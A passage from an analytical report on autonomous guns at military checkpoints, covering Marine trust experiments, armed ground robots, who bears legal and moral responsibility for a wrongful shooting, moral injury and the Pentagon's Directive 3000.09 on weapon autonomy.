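Drivers also need to predict what the robot will do, although they are not part of the team in these designs. A driver who sees a turret turn to follow the car may brake, freeze or speed up. A sign in the local language explaining that the turret turns towards every car would cost very little.

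### The Camp Lejeune experiment

In *This Is My Robot*, Yurkovich (2020), a Marine major, tested whether Marines trust a robot more when they believe they have trained it themselves. He ran the experiment at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina in February 2020 with 40 infantry Marines, all men, ranking from lance corporal to sergeant. Nearly all were in the last week of an advanced infantry course. He had planned for 50 participants but lost two days to snow and the course's schedule.

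The robot was a small unarmed one, borrowed from a bomb disposal company, and it could move only by remote control. The Marines did not know this. The experiment went as follows:

1. Each Marine did a counting task alone, to set a baseline. Red blocks appeared on a screen, and he had five seconds to count them and five to enter the number.
2. He played a video game in which he steered a virtual copy of the robot through hallways, rooms and a courtyard. The researchers told 19 Marines that the robot was learning from the way they played, and showed them a diagram of a neural network that changed as they went. They told the other 21 only that they were learning what the robot could do.
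3. He chose between driving the real robot by remote control and letting it run in autonomous mode. The researchers told the second group that this mode was the best in Silicon Valley.
4. If he chose remote control, the researchers pretended that the controller would not connect and asked him to use autonomous mode instead.
5. The robot searched a courtyard and a building while he did the counting task again and watched its video on a second screen. A hidden researcher was driving it.
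6. He said when he was ready to send Marines into the building, then filled in a 12-question survey on trust.

For the Marines who thought they had trained the robot, the hidden driver copied some of their choices in the game, such as how fast to cross the courtyard and whether to inspect a cardboard box. For the others, he drove the same way every time. Yurkovich measured trust using the Marines' choice of mode, their performance on the counting task, their eye movements recorded by eye-tracking glasses, and their survey answers.

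| | Believed they had trained the robot | Believed it came ready-made |
|---|---|---|
| Chose autonomous mode | 12 of 19 (63%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Trust score, from 1 to 7 | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Average number of looks at the robot's screen | 37.2 | 36.6 |
| Average time spent on the game | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |

Only the difference in time spent on the game was statistically significant. If the training story had no effect, a gap in mode choice at least as large as the one observed would still occur by chance about one time in six. Trust scores differed slightly in the opposite direction. The official Marine Corps account, *NPS Researchers, Marines Explore the Trust Factor in Human-Machine Teaming* (Chagoya, 2020), nevertheless quotes a member of the research team as concluding that Marines would trust a robot more if they were involved in its development from the start. The results do not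 establish this, but a study of 40 people could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, so they do not rule it out either.

The deception may also have made the results less clear. Nineteen of the 40 Marines had asked to drive the robot themselves and then had to use a mode they had not chosen. Some asked how the data from the game reached the robot, so they may have doubted the cover story.

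More fundamentally, the experiment is hard to apply to a checkpoint because it measured how much the Marines trusted the robot but not whether they were right to. Yurkovich counted fewer looks at the robot's screen as a sign of greater trust. That is reasonable for a robot searching an empty building, but with a gun aimed at traffic, fewer looks could be the start of complacency. A checkpoint version of the experiment would have the robot make mistakes and count how many the Marines caught.

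The choice of control mode may be the most useful result for a checkpoint. Nearly half of these Marines wanted to drive the unarmed robot themselves, even though they knew they would have another task at the same time.

Yurkovich recommends letting Marines shape a robot's behaviour in a game and then rehearse with it. In his example, a robot moves into a firing position with a Marine and makes only non-lethal decisions, such as where to move and how fast. Extending the method to decisions about firing would be risky. A Marine who trained a checkpoint gun on his own reactions would find it easy to predict, but if he tended to misread nervous drivers, the gun would repeat his errors, and agreement between them about a car would be very weak evidence that the judgment was correct.

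### What senior officers say they would trust

Paul Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and described the results in a collection published by the Modern War Institute at West Point. The US military draws its generals and admirals from such officers. Each participant read nine scenarios about a new AI-enhanced technology in a hypothetical war and rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust working with it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including what the technology did, how precise it was and how closely humans supervised it.

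The officers trusted the technology more when humans supervised it, when it rarely misidentified targets and when its task was non-lethal, such as gathering intelligence. Their trust fell sharply when it used lethal force autonomously. They also gave weight to protecting civilians and their own troops, and to succeeding in the mission. One officer distrusted any system that could kill a thousand or more civilians to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American troops.

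Another officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. That figure could mislead officers at a checkpoint, since nearly every car flagged by the 99 percent accurate machine in the worked example was harmless. An officer who approved the gun because of its overall accuracy might not expect so many false alarms.

Lushenko's sample was not representative, and he asked about a war against a major power, not policing traffic. The officers were also much more senior than the corporals who would stand at the post. Their views matter mainly because people at their level would decide which mode the gun runs in. The survey suggests that many would be reluctant to let it fire by itself, at least when nobody is under attack, though a commander who had just lost Marines to a car bomb might answer differently.

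### Robot dogs and the Mission Master

In May 2024, the arms company Onyx Industries said Marine Forces Special Operations Command (MARSOC) had two four-legged robots carrying the company's rifles. Altman and Parken (2024), in *Rifle-Armed Robot Dogs Now Being Tested By Marine Special Operators*, quote Eric Shell, the company's head of business development, as saying the command was using them for tunnel work and perimeter security. The system scans for drones, people and vehicles, locks on to them and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. MARSOC responded that it was evaluating the robot dogs, not fielding them, and that a weapon was only one of many things they could carry.

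heise online's *U.S. Marines test autonomous robot dog with weapon system* reported that the dogs could engage targets autonomously but that the Marines did not want to use this function. Shell's description does not support that claim. It has the machine finding and following a target by itself, with a human in the loop for the shot.

Shell also said that an operator could control the weapon from anywhere in the world. This is an obvious advantage in tunnels, but at a checkpoint the operator would lose the direct view of the car and driver, which is the main thing a Marine beside the gun can add.

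The Mission Master, a wheeled vehicle made by Rheinmetall, has gone further into service. The company showed Marines an armed version in a live-fire demonstration in Ohio in February 2024. Rheinmetall (2024) described its uses, including sentry overwatch, as "remote operated". The autonomy it described was for driving. Marines had used the vehicles to carry supplies and casualties, and the vehicles drove themselves on road marches of up to 50 km.

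In September 2026, Rheinmetall (2026) announced an order for 12 more vehicles for the Warfighting Laboratory. It listed the "integration and fielding" of its Fieldranger remote weapon station among earlier milestones in its work with the Corps. In the announcement, Rheinmetall described the new vehicles mainly as a way to move supplies and did not say that any would carry guns.

Rheinmetall's policy is to keep a human in the loop for every use of force, according to a company statement quoted in Overt Defense's *Rheinmetall Mission Master-Armed Reconnaissance UGV Unveiled* (2020). But its software may come to influence that human's decision. According to Defense Update, the company was using AI on the reconnaissance version to track the behavior of people and objects and assess their intentions. If the software labeled a car "hostile intent" at a checkpoint, it would be making the judgment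 the Marine is there to make, and the experiments on advice suggest that many people would accept the label.

| Robot | What it does by itself | Who fires |
|---|---|---|
| MAARS | Corrects the aim for wind and range | The operator |
| MARSOC's robot dogs | Scan, detect and lock on to targets | The operator, after an alert, by the maker's account |
| Mission Master with a gun | Drives itself | A remote operator, by the maker's account |

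All three keep a human in the loop, as most foreign sentry guns do. No publicly known Marine trial has put a Marine on the loop with an armed ground robot, so nobody outside the military can say from experience how well Marines would use a veto.

### Marines who walked past the machine

In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, former Army sniper Paul Scharre describes a test he heard about from Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. For six days, engineers improved a robot's software for detecting people while a group of Marines walked around in front of it. Then they parked the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged the Marines to reach it from a long way off without being detected.

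All eight Marines approached without the software detecting them. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres. Two others crept up under a cardboard box, giggling, and one stripped the branches from a fir tree and shuffled forward behind them. The software had learned to recognise people by the way they walk, and none of these Marines was walking. A human guard would have spotted them at once, even without training to look for such tricks.

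The story is an anecdote about early software trained for a few days, and a current system would probably detect a Marine in a somersault. The Marines also approached on foot, not in cars. But like real attackers, they knew the machine and were trying to beat it. A detection rate measured on ordinary traffic does not show how well the machine will detect such people.

A guard has good reason to trust the machine when it doesn't flag a car. In the worked example, only about one unflagged car in 990,000 carried a bomb. If attackers learned to evade the machine half the time, that would rise to about one in 20,000. At a post with 1,000 cars a day, a bomber would then get past the machine about every 20 days instead of once in nearly three years. If attackers always evaded it, as the eight Marines did, the lack of a flag would be no evidence that a car was safe.

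The Marine could not notice the change from day to day. Under any of these assumptions, thousands of unflagged cars would pass harmlessly before the first attack, and each would seem to confirm that the machine was working. Commanders could find out sooner by testing the detector as DARPA did. With the gun unloaded, they could regularly send Marines in ordinary cars to try to get past the detector, then tell the guards how many succeeded. Between these tests, someone at the post still has to look at the cars that the machine has not flagged.

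### Dividing the work at a shared post

The trials and the earlier cases suggest leaving the machine to measure speed, follow several cars at once and watch all night, since it is better suited to those tasks. The Marine can then concentrate on noticing a driver's confusion, or something odd that the software has no category for, which a person is better placed to do.

A Marine should talk to drivers, with an interpreter if necessary. A loudspeaker on the robot can carry the Marine's voice further up the road, so nobody has to walk out to a suspicious car. Recorded warnings are useful when there is little time, but a recording cannot answer a driver who shouts back that his brakes have failed. If the robot takes voice commands, they should differ from the words Marines use with drivers, so that yelling "Stop!" at a car does not also give the robot an order.

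The Marine who operates the gun should not be the only one watching the road, for the reason Jenkins gave. A second Marine could watch without a screen and call out a judgement about a car before hearing whether the machine had flagged it. In the flight simulator, two-person crews sharing the same automation did no better than individuals, so the second Marine is most useful with a separate view. That Marine would also look at the cars the machine had not flagged.

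Only the operator should be able to approve a robot's shot, but every Marine at the post should be able to stop it. A Marine standing beside the lane may see children in the car while the operator sees only the bonnet and the glare of headlights. Each Marine could carry a stop button, and the gun could have one too. The extra buttons would make mistaken halts more likely, and a mistaken halt might let a bomber through. They would matter most with a human on the loop, though they would not lengthen the veto window.

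According to QinetiQ, MAARS works only while it is receiving coded instructions from its operator. If the signal fails, the gun stops working, so the Marines need enough rifles and barriers to hold the post without it. UTACC's specification, as quoted by Wilcox and Chenoweth, requires that the loss of one member not stop any other from continuing the mission. That requirement is sensible for a robot carrying ammunition, but not for one that can fire by itself.

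The Marines also have to know when the link has failed. A frozen picture of an empty road looks much like a live one, and no alerts arrive whether the connection is dead or the traffic is safe. A running clock in the corner of the picture and a loud alarm would make the failure obvious. Any approval to fire that has already been sent should expire within a second or so, because the link might otherwise come back and deliver it after the driver had stopped and put his hands up.

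## Who answers for a wrongful shooting

A family of four is driving at 50 km/h towards the post in the worked example when their brakes fail. The driver sounds the horn and flashes the headlights, but the car passes the warning signs without slowing, and the machine flags it. When the three-second warning ends, the car is about 94 metres away and will pass the 30-metre point in 4.6 seconds.

In the first version, the Marine is in the loop. The screen shows a box around the car with the word "threat", and the Marine approves the shot after two seconds. The gun fires when the car is about 67 metres away and kills the whole family. In the second version, the Marine is on the loop. The screen shows the target, the Marine does not press the stop button, and the gun fires at the 30-metre point, again killing the whole family.

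No court is publicly known to have ruled on a wrongful shooting by an autonomous weapon at a military checkpoint. The closest prosecution followed a death caused by a self-driving car. The rest of this section applies general rules to a hypothetical shooting.

### Whether the shooting was lawful

The law of armed conflict forbids soldiers to direct attacks at civilians, a rule known as distinction. The family were civilians, but whether the shooting was lawful depends on what the people responsible knew or could have found out at the time. Under a 2023 change to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, quoted in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* from West Point's Lieber Institute, decision-makers must presume that people are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military targets. Another Lieber Institute commentary argues that international law requires decision-makers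 to consider all relevant information that is reasonably available.

The machine's flag is part of that information, but only about 1 flagged car in 100 is an attacker. The driver's failure to slow down adds to the evidence. If nine in ten harmless drivers slow down at the warning and no attackers do, a flagged car that keeps coming has about a 1 in 11 chance of being an attacker. The law sets no percentage at which the presumption ends, but a Marine who knew these odds would need some further reason to fire, and the horn and headlights weighed against firing.

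Soldiers must also take precautions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions as its source for commanders' duties. Article 57 of the protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* describes similar duties. How much verification is feasible depends on the time available. A two-second decision would be too slow for a car at 80 km/h, but this Marine could have watched the family's car for another 2.6 seconds.

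The duty also covers whoever planned the checkpoint, who could have added a barrier or an empty lane for a car that cannot stop. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits when, where and how commanders may use autonomous weapons but does not justify banning them outright. The limits would be strict on a road full of civilians.

The Marine's best defence is probably self-defence under the rules of engagement, which depends on somebody reasonably believing that an attack is imminent. The Marine presumably believed this in the first version, but perhaps nobody did in the second. The commander who switched the gun on believed only that cars behaving in certain ways are dangerous. Unless the Marine looked at the car and silently concluded that the driver meant to attack, no person judged this driver's intent. A lawyer might argue that the commander made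 the judgement in advance through the gun's settings, but those settings could not cover the horn unless somebody had thought of it.

### The Marine who approved and the Marine who did nothing

Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but a Marine who honestly mistook the family for bombers did not intend to attack civilians. US military law has lesser offences that require no intent to kill, including dereliction of duty and involuntary manslaughter through culpable negligence. An investigator would therefore ask what a reasonable Marine would have done with the same training, on-screen information and time to decide.

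There may be no settled answer. According to a 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for a commander who has 90 seconds to approve an AI's recommendation. The article suggests questions for a legal officer to ask, ending with "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?" The Marine has less than half of the commander's 90 seconds. At a checkpoint, the unit would have to decide before the watch what a Marine must see, besides the flag, to approve a shot.

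In the second version, the Marine is at fault only if they had a duty and a real chance to intervene. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives similar conditions for moral responsibility. People must be able to make the decision and reasonably foresee its consequences, and circumstances outside their control can excuse them. Whether the Marine is at fault therefore depends largely on why they did not press the button.

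| Why the Marine did not stop the gun | How far the Marine seems to be at fault |
|---|---|
| Looked at the car and took it for an attack | About as much as the Marine who approved |
| Was unsure and left it to the gun | Depends on whether orders were to veto when in doubt |
| Was watching a film on a phone | Heavily, if there was time to veto |
| Was checking another car, as ordered | Little; whoever assigned both jobs is more to blame |
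| Pressed the button too late | Little or not at all |

The gun's log would look almost the same in the first four cases, because it would record only that no veto arrived. In the first version, the log would show that the Marine pressed the button, but not whether the Marine had looked at the car. Investigators would need video of the Marine and a recording of the screen to tell whether the Marine had been careless.

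### The commander, the developer and the state

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable if they "knew or should have known" of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. International Business Times' *Killer robots* quotes this test from Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which argues that it would rarely apply to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch reasons that a robot cannot have the mental state a crime requires, so it never commits a crime for the commander to prevent. This is a serious obstacle to holding the commander liable in the second version. In the first version, the subordinate is human, but if the Marine made an honest and reasonable mistake, there is again no underlying crime.

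*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which discusses military cyber operations, adds that a commander can deny knowing what an autonomous system would do. This is possible because the commander authorises the system well before it attacks, and a fast machine may give no warning that something is about to go wrong.

That excuse would be weak at this checkpoint. If 1,000 cars passed each day, the gun in the worked example would fire on about five harmless cars a day with a Marine on the loop, and about one every two days with a Marine in the loop. The false alarms would have shown up in proper tests before the gun arrived, or in the first day's deaths. A prosecutor could argue that the commander was reckless, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, without having to prove that anyone else had committed a crime. The legal scholar Neha Jain has examined which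 existing doctrines could apply to people in this position, according to IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*. The prosecutor's case would be much weaker if the gun had worked for a year without a mistake.

The developer's software made the same error in both versions. Human Rights Watch notes that programmers and manufacturers may not know what circumstances a weapon will encounter. A developer has a good defence if it warned the Marines that the software could not recognise brake failure, but not if it hid failed tests. US courts also shield contractors from many lawsuits if they built equipment to government specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about. The officials who accepted the software would also face scrutiny, because the Pentagon's AI principles, quoted in Bain's *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks* (2026), make its personnel responsible for development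 as well as use.

The deaths are easiest to attribute to the state, because the international rules on state responsibility treat the conduct of a country's armed forces as its own. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that this does not depend on who or what carried out the act, so the United States would be in the same position in both versions. But it would legally have to make amends only if the shooting broke international law, and a reasonable mistake may not have done so. Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", described in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), would hold states responsible for harm caused by autonomous weapons because no individual may have had the necessary intent.

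Relatives would still need the military to investigate and acknowledge what happened. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon gutted its programme for reducing and responding to civilian harm, though it may restore part of the programme. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) found that the US military had not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025.

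### Whether a machine's choice can leave nobody responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that using sufficiently autonomous weapons would be unethical because nobody could fairly take the blame for their crimes. His starting point is that someone must be responsible for each death in a just war. The victims' relatives have a right to know who that is and why the person was killed. He then considers who it could be:

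- **The programmers** are not to blame if they disclosed the risk of mistakes, or if the machine has learned to make choices they could not predict.
- **The commander** is responsible for a weapon that sometimes misses, as with artillery. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, it would be unfair to punish the commander for its choices.
- **The machine** cannot be punished, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

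Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to be responsible themselves. Other philosophers call the resulting lack of anyone to hold responsible a "responsibility gap."

He thinks requiring human approval would avoid the problem only until combat became too fast for people to keep up. He also raises a doubt about human approval that applies to the first version. He asks whether a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to label aircraft as friendly or hostile is responsible if the label is wrong. The Marine who trusted the word "threat" is in a similar position, although the Marine could also look at the car.

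The gap is clearest for machines much more independent than this gun. Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. A gun that applies fixed limits on speed and distance is still like them. If its software learned from thousands of drivers, it might be impossible to predict how the gun would respond to a particular car, but testers could still measure how often it was wrong. Similarly, an artillery officer cannot say where each shell will land but knows roughly how widely they scatter. The comparison no longer holds if commanders move the gun to a town where people drive differently and do not retest it.

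Several replies put responsibility back on the commander. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander is morally to blame because he or she chose whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors. *Warfare* (2026) agrees that whoever decided to use the weapon may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon, but concedes that this can seem unfair when the machine does something unpredictable. It is quite predictable that a weapon at a checkpoint might mistake a car with failed brakes for an attack, so the argument for blaming the commander is stronger there than for a machine roaming a battlefield.

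Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. This would give the victim's relatives somebody to hold to account, and a general who had to accept that responsibility would probably ask hard questions about false alarms. But the person who agrees to take the blame may not deserve it, and a careless developer might escape it.

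Devitt proposes that commanders decide beforehand what the system may do, when they have time to think and to watch it in simulations. Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients record their wishes before they become too ill to decide. A directive for the gun could specify how it must treat a car that sounds its horn and does not slow down. If the directive omitted such cars, investigators could ask the person who signed it why.

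Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question and defend the use of some killer robots. Having someone to blame does not make a gun safe, since a commander could accept full responsibility for a weapon that shot five families a day. A gun that made far fewer mistakes than human guards might be worth using even if it were hard to hold anyone responsible for its rare errors.

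### When the nearest person takes the blame

A crumple zone is the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) applies the term to an operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. Elish is writing about blame from the public and the press, not legal liability.

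One of her cases later ended in a conviction. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over if the system failed. Uber had turned off the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on Vasquez to brake. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not correctly identify her or predict that she would move into the car's path. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. According to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' probation.

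Vasquez was at least partly at fault. The authorities said she had been streaming a television show, while her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program. Federal investigators named her failure to watch the road as the main cause, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its oversight of drivers. The prosecutor told the judge that she "had one job and one job only". A prosecutor could say the same of a Marine on the loop, who would have less time to react than Vasquez did.

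In the first version, the Marine deserves some of the blame for approving the shot with 2.6 seconds to spare. The Marine becomes a crumple zone if the inquiry ignores the misleading label on the screen and the lack of an escape lane. The term "crumple zone" fits the second version better, because by the ResQu measure the Marine has only about half as much influence over whom the gun shoots. At 80 km/h, with 1.4 seconds to veto, almost any blame for failing to stop the gun would be unfair.

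Procurement rules could make this worse. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so any remaining failure looks like pilot error. If a contract for the gun specified a veto window of 1.4 seconds, a gun that met it would have worked as designed, and the only recorded failure would be the Marine's.

The operator does not always take the blame for a failure. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see that it had malfunctioned, and months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public. Military investigators have also been lenient with people who fired, finding that the soldiers who shot at Calipari's car and the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed their rules. After a checkpoint shooting,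 an inquiry might therefore clear the Marine and find nobody else at fault, leaving the family's relatives with the gap Sparrow feared.

### What the Marine has to live with

The Marine may still feel guilty after being cleared by an inquiry. Moral injury is the harm people suffer when they do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs, so the term covers the Marine who did not veto the shooting. It overlaps with post-traumatic stress disorder but centres more on guilt, shame and alienation than on fear.

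Some writers expect autonomous weapons to spare soldiers moral injury. Paul Scharre has suggested that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer it if machines bore the burden of killing, although he worries about what would become of people who handed that burden over. Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar go further and treat protecting soldiers from such trauma as an ethical reason to deploy the weapons. In *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), Jonathan Alexander, a US Navy officer, replies that both arguments assume the operator will feel little connection to what the machine does.

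Alexander draws on the problem of moral luck, which arises when people judge themselves or others for things outside their control. In Bernard Williams's example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He will still feel terrible, and we would think something was wrong with him if he did not. Alexander expects the same reaction from someone whose weapon selects and kills the wrong person on its own. The comparison especially fits the Marine who pressed the stop button too late.

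Alexander also points to the bonds soldiers form with robots. Bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named theirs, sometimes held funerals for them, and asked for damaged robots to be repaired rather than replaced. A few soldiers risked their lives to protect one. If a Marine comes to see the gun as a teammate or an extension of the self, Alexander argues, its killings may feel like the Marine's own. He compares this with the Marine's Rifle Creed, which says of Marine and rifle, "We will become part of each other." But the bomb disposal robots were saving soldiers' lives, and grief at losing one is not evidence that a soldier would feel guilty if it killed a child. A Marine might instead feel betrayed by the gun.

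Alexander calls his article a "theoretical exploration" and has no data on people whose autonomous weapons have killed someone. The nearest evidence comes from drone crews. One study he cites found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, and a review reported more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. These findings count against the idea that distance protects people. They are weaker evidence about delegation, because drone crews, like a Marine in the loop, decide for themselves whether to kill. Diagnoses of depression and anxiety also don't directly measure moral injury.

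Distance would not protect the Marine at the checkpoint anyway. In the second version, the car stops about 30 metres away, and the Marine may be the first to open its doors. Having less control might not protect the Marine either. Alexander quotes Galliott's suggestion that operators may suffer moral injury because a system limits their power to oversee killing in line with their own values. A Marine who had 1.4 seconds to stop the shot, rather than the decision to approve it, may still regret agreeing to stand there at all.

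A guard who killed the family with a rifle could suffer just as much, so a fair test would compare guards with rifles, Marines in the loop and Marines on the loop. It would also have to count how often Marines are involved in such deaths under each arrangement. In the worked example, this happens about nine times as often on the loop as in the loop. Even if each shooting hurt the Marine on the loop somewhat less, on-the-loop supervision could easily do Marines more harm in total.

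## What the Pentagon directive and the UN talks require

The main American rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It governs whether Marines could put the gun on the road and how a person would have to supervise it there.

### Human judgment without a loop

The Pentagon directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In principle, then, it permits a gun that fires unless a Marine stops it.

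In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is wrong if being in the loop means approving the particular engagement, but it could be right if the loop includes the decision to switch the weapon on. DiNapoli says people can stretch the term this way.

Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service reads the directive in this broader way. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on Congress's annual defence bill, quotes her as saying that the directive requires human involvement in deciding "how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon, but not manual control. For example, a person might assess the surroundings and deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. At the checkpoint, a lieutenant might satisfy the directive by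 studying the road at dawn and switching on the gun before any of that day's drivers arrived.

Brennan Deveraux, a US Army strategist, similarly argued in January 2026 that humans control autonomous weapons through design, tasking and deployment. For the checkpoint gun, engineers would choose what marks a car as a threat, a commander would set the hours and the speed limit, and Marines would decide where to put the gun and the wire. The effect of slower traffic in the worked example showed that these choices matter a great deal.

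But all these choices are about cars in general, not a particular driver such as the one whose brakes failed. Deveraux's argument is more persuasive for a weapon used against warships in an empty stretch of sea, where a commander can be fairly sure in advance that whatever matches the description is a target. Nearly everything that matches on a public road will be harmless.

Liang points out that "appropriate" has no clear definition. This vagueness lets one policy cover both a missile battery and a checkpoint. A lawyer could reasonably argue that civilian traffic calls for much closer supervision than incoming missiles do, but nothing in the directive would settle the matter if a commander disagreed.

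The directive is more specific about design and testing. Its requirements would rule out several of the faults in the earlier cases:

| Requirement | What it would mean at the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| The weapon works in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt | Testers try to sneak cars past the detector, as the Marines did on foot |
| It completes an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stops or asks the operator | It does not go on firing at a car that has stopped |
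| The controls make clear what the operator does and what the machine does | Nobody releases the safety without knowing that the gun will then fire, as may have happened with the Patriot launchers |
| The operator gets clear feedback on the system's status | A frozen picture does not look like an empty road |

### Three officials, twice

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the review before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the review before fielding.

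Before development begins, the Pentagon directive requires senior officials to verify that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and things that are not targets, including almost every driver at a checkpoint. Before fielding, they must verify that tests have shown how the weapon performs in realistic conditions, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

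The U.S. Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from these senior reviews, though not from the rest of the directive:

| Exempt weapon | Could it include a checkpoint weapon? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | Yes, if the gun needs approval for each target in every mode |
| Operator-supervised, defending a manned site or vehicle against urgent or massed attacks by materiel targets | Doubtful |
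| Operator-supervised, defending a deployed robot against materiel targets | Possibly, if the gun protects a robot |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-kinetic force against materiel targets | Not a gun, but perhaps a device that stalls engines with radio waves |

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what the gun is designed to do as well as how the Marines plan to use it. A gun that offers an autonomous mode, like the Super aEgis II, would need senior review even if its owners promised to approve each shot. A gun locked so that it cannot fire without human approval would be exempt unless someone later added an autonomous mode.

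Approval also covers only certain conditions. An approved gun can need both reviews again if a commander moves it to a substantially different setting or gives it substantially different targets. Officials who approved a gun for an empty desert perimeter might not approve it for a road into a town.

### Whether a car with a driver is "materiel"

The exemption for defending manned sites covers the situation most like a checkpoint. It applies to supervised weapons that "select and engage materiel targets for local defense" against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapon must be defending either an installation with people in it or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard.

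A car bomb is certainly time-critical, and a permanent base gate is part of an installation. It is less clear that a roadblock Marines set up for an afternoon counts as an installation. They might argue that the gun was defending their Humvees, but that would be harder to argue if some of them were standing in the road, as on the Baghdad ramp.

The harder question is whether the car is a materiel target. It can reasonably be argued that it is, because the gun aims at a vehicle. Having a person aboard does not seem to rule this out, since Patriot and Aegis can both fire at crewed aircraft under supervision. The 2012 version of the directive instead excluded selecting humans as targets, but a manufacturer could say that its software selects cars.

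The opposing argument seems stronger the more the decision to fire depends on the driver rather than the vehicle. An incoming missile is a weapon whoever launched it, but an ordinary car becomes a target at a checkpoint only because of what its driver appears to intend. The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms also defines materiel, roughly, as the items needed to equip, operate, maintain and support military activities. A car packed with explosives might meet that definition, but a family's taxi would not. A gun that also fired at people on foot would clearly fall outside the exemption.

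The directive does not settle the point, so a cautious lawyer would send the gun for senior review, where officials could still approve it. The exemption depends on the gun's intended use, so a high false alarm rate would not by itself disqualify it. Testers and reviewers would have to catch that problem.

The exemption for defending robots does not mention urgent or massed attacks. So if Marines parked an armed robot 100 metres up the road, a supervised gun protecting the robot could arguably skip the senior reviews more easily than one protecting the Marines. The laws of war and the rules of engagement would still apply, and it would be hard to justify killing a driver to save an unoccupied machine.

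### Waivers and secrecy

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, and a run of car bombings might well look like such a case. The separate requirement for human judgment would still apply.

The U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defence act for 2026, requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about each waiver within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long the waiver is expected to last. Basumallik and colleagues would also require an update when a waiver lasts longer than expected, since a temporary exception could otherwise continue for years.

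At a busy post, the gun in the worked example would fire on about five harmless cars a day, or about 150 in the thirty days before the notice was due. Any sane commander would switch it off on the first day, but out of their own judgment rather than because of the law.

The public learns much less than Congress. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through review. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Pentagon has ever reviewed a gun of this kind, or how its officials interpreted "materiel" if it did.

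### The revision Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the policy every year. No revised directive was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. If the Pentagon has made an unpublished change, an earlier law requires it to brief the defence committees within 30 days.

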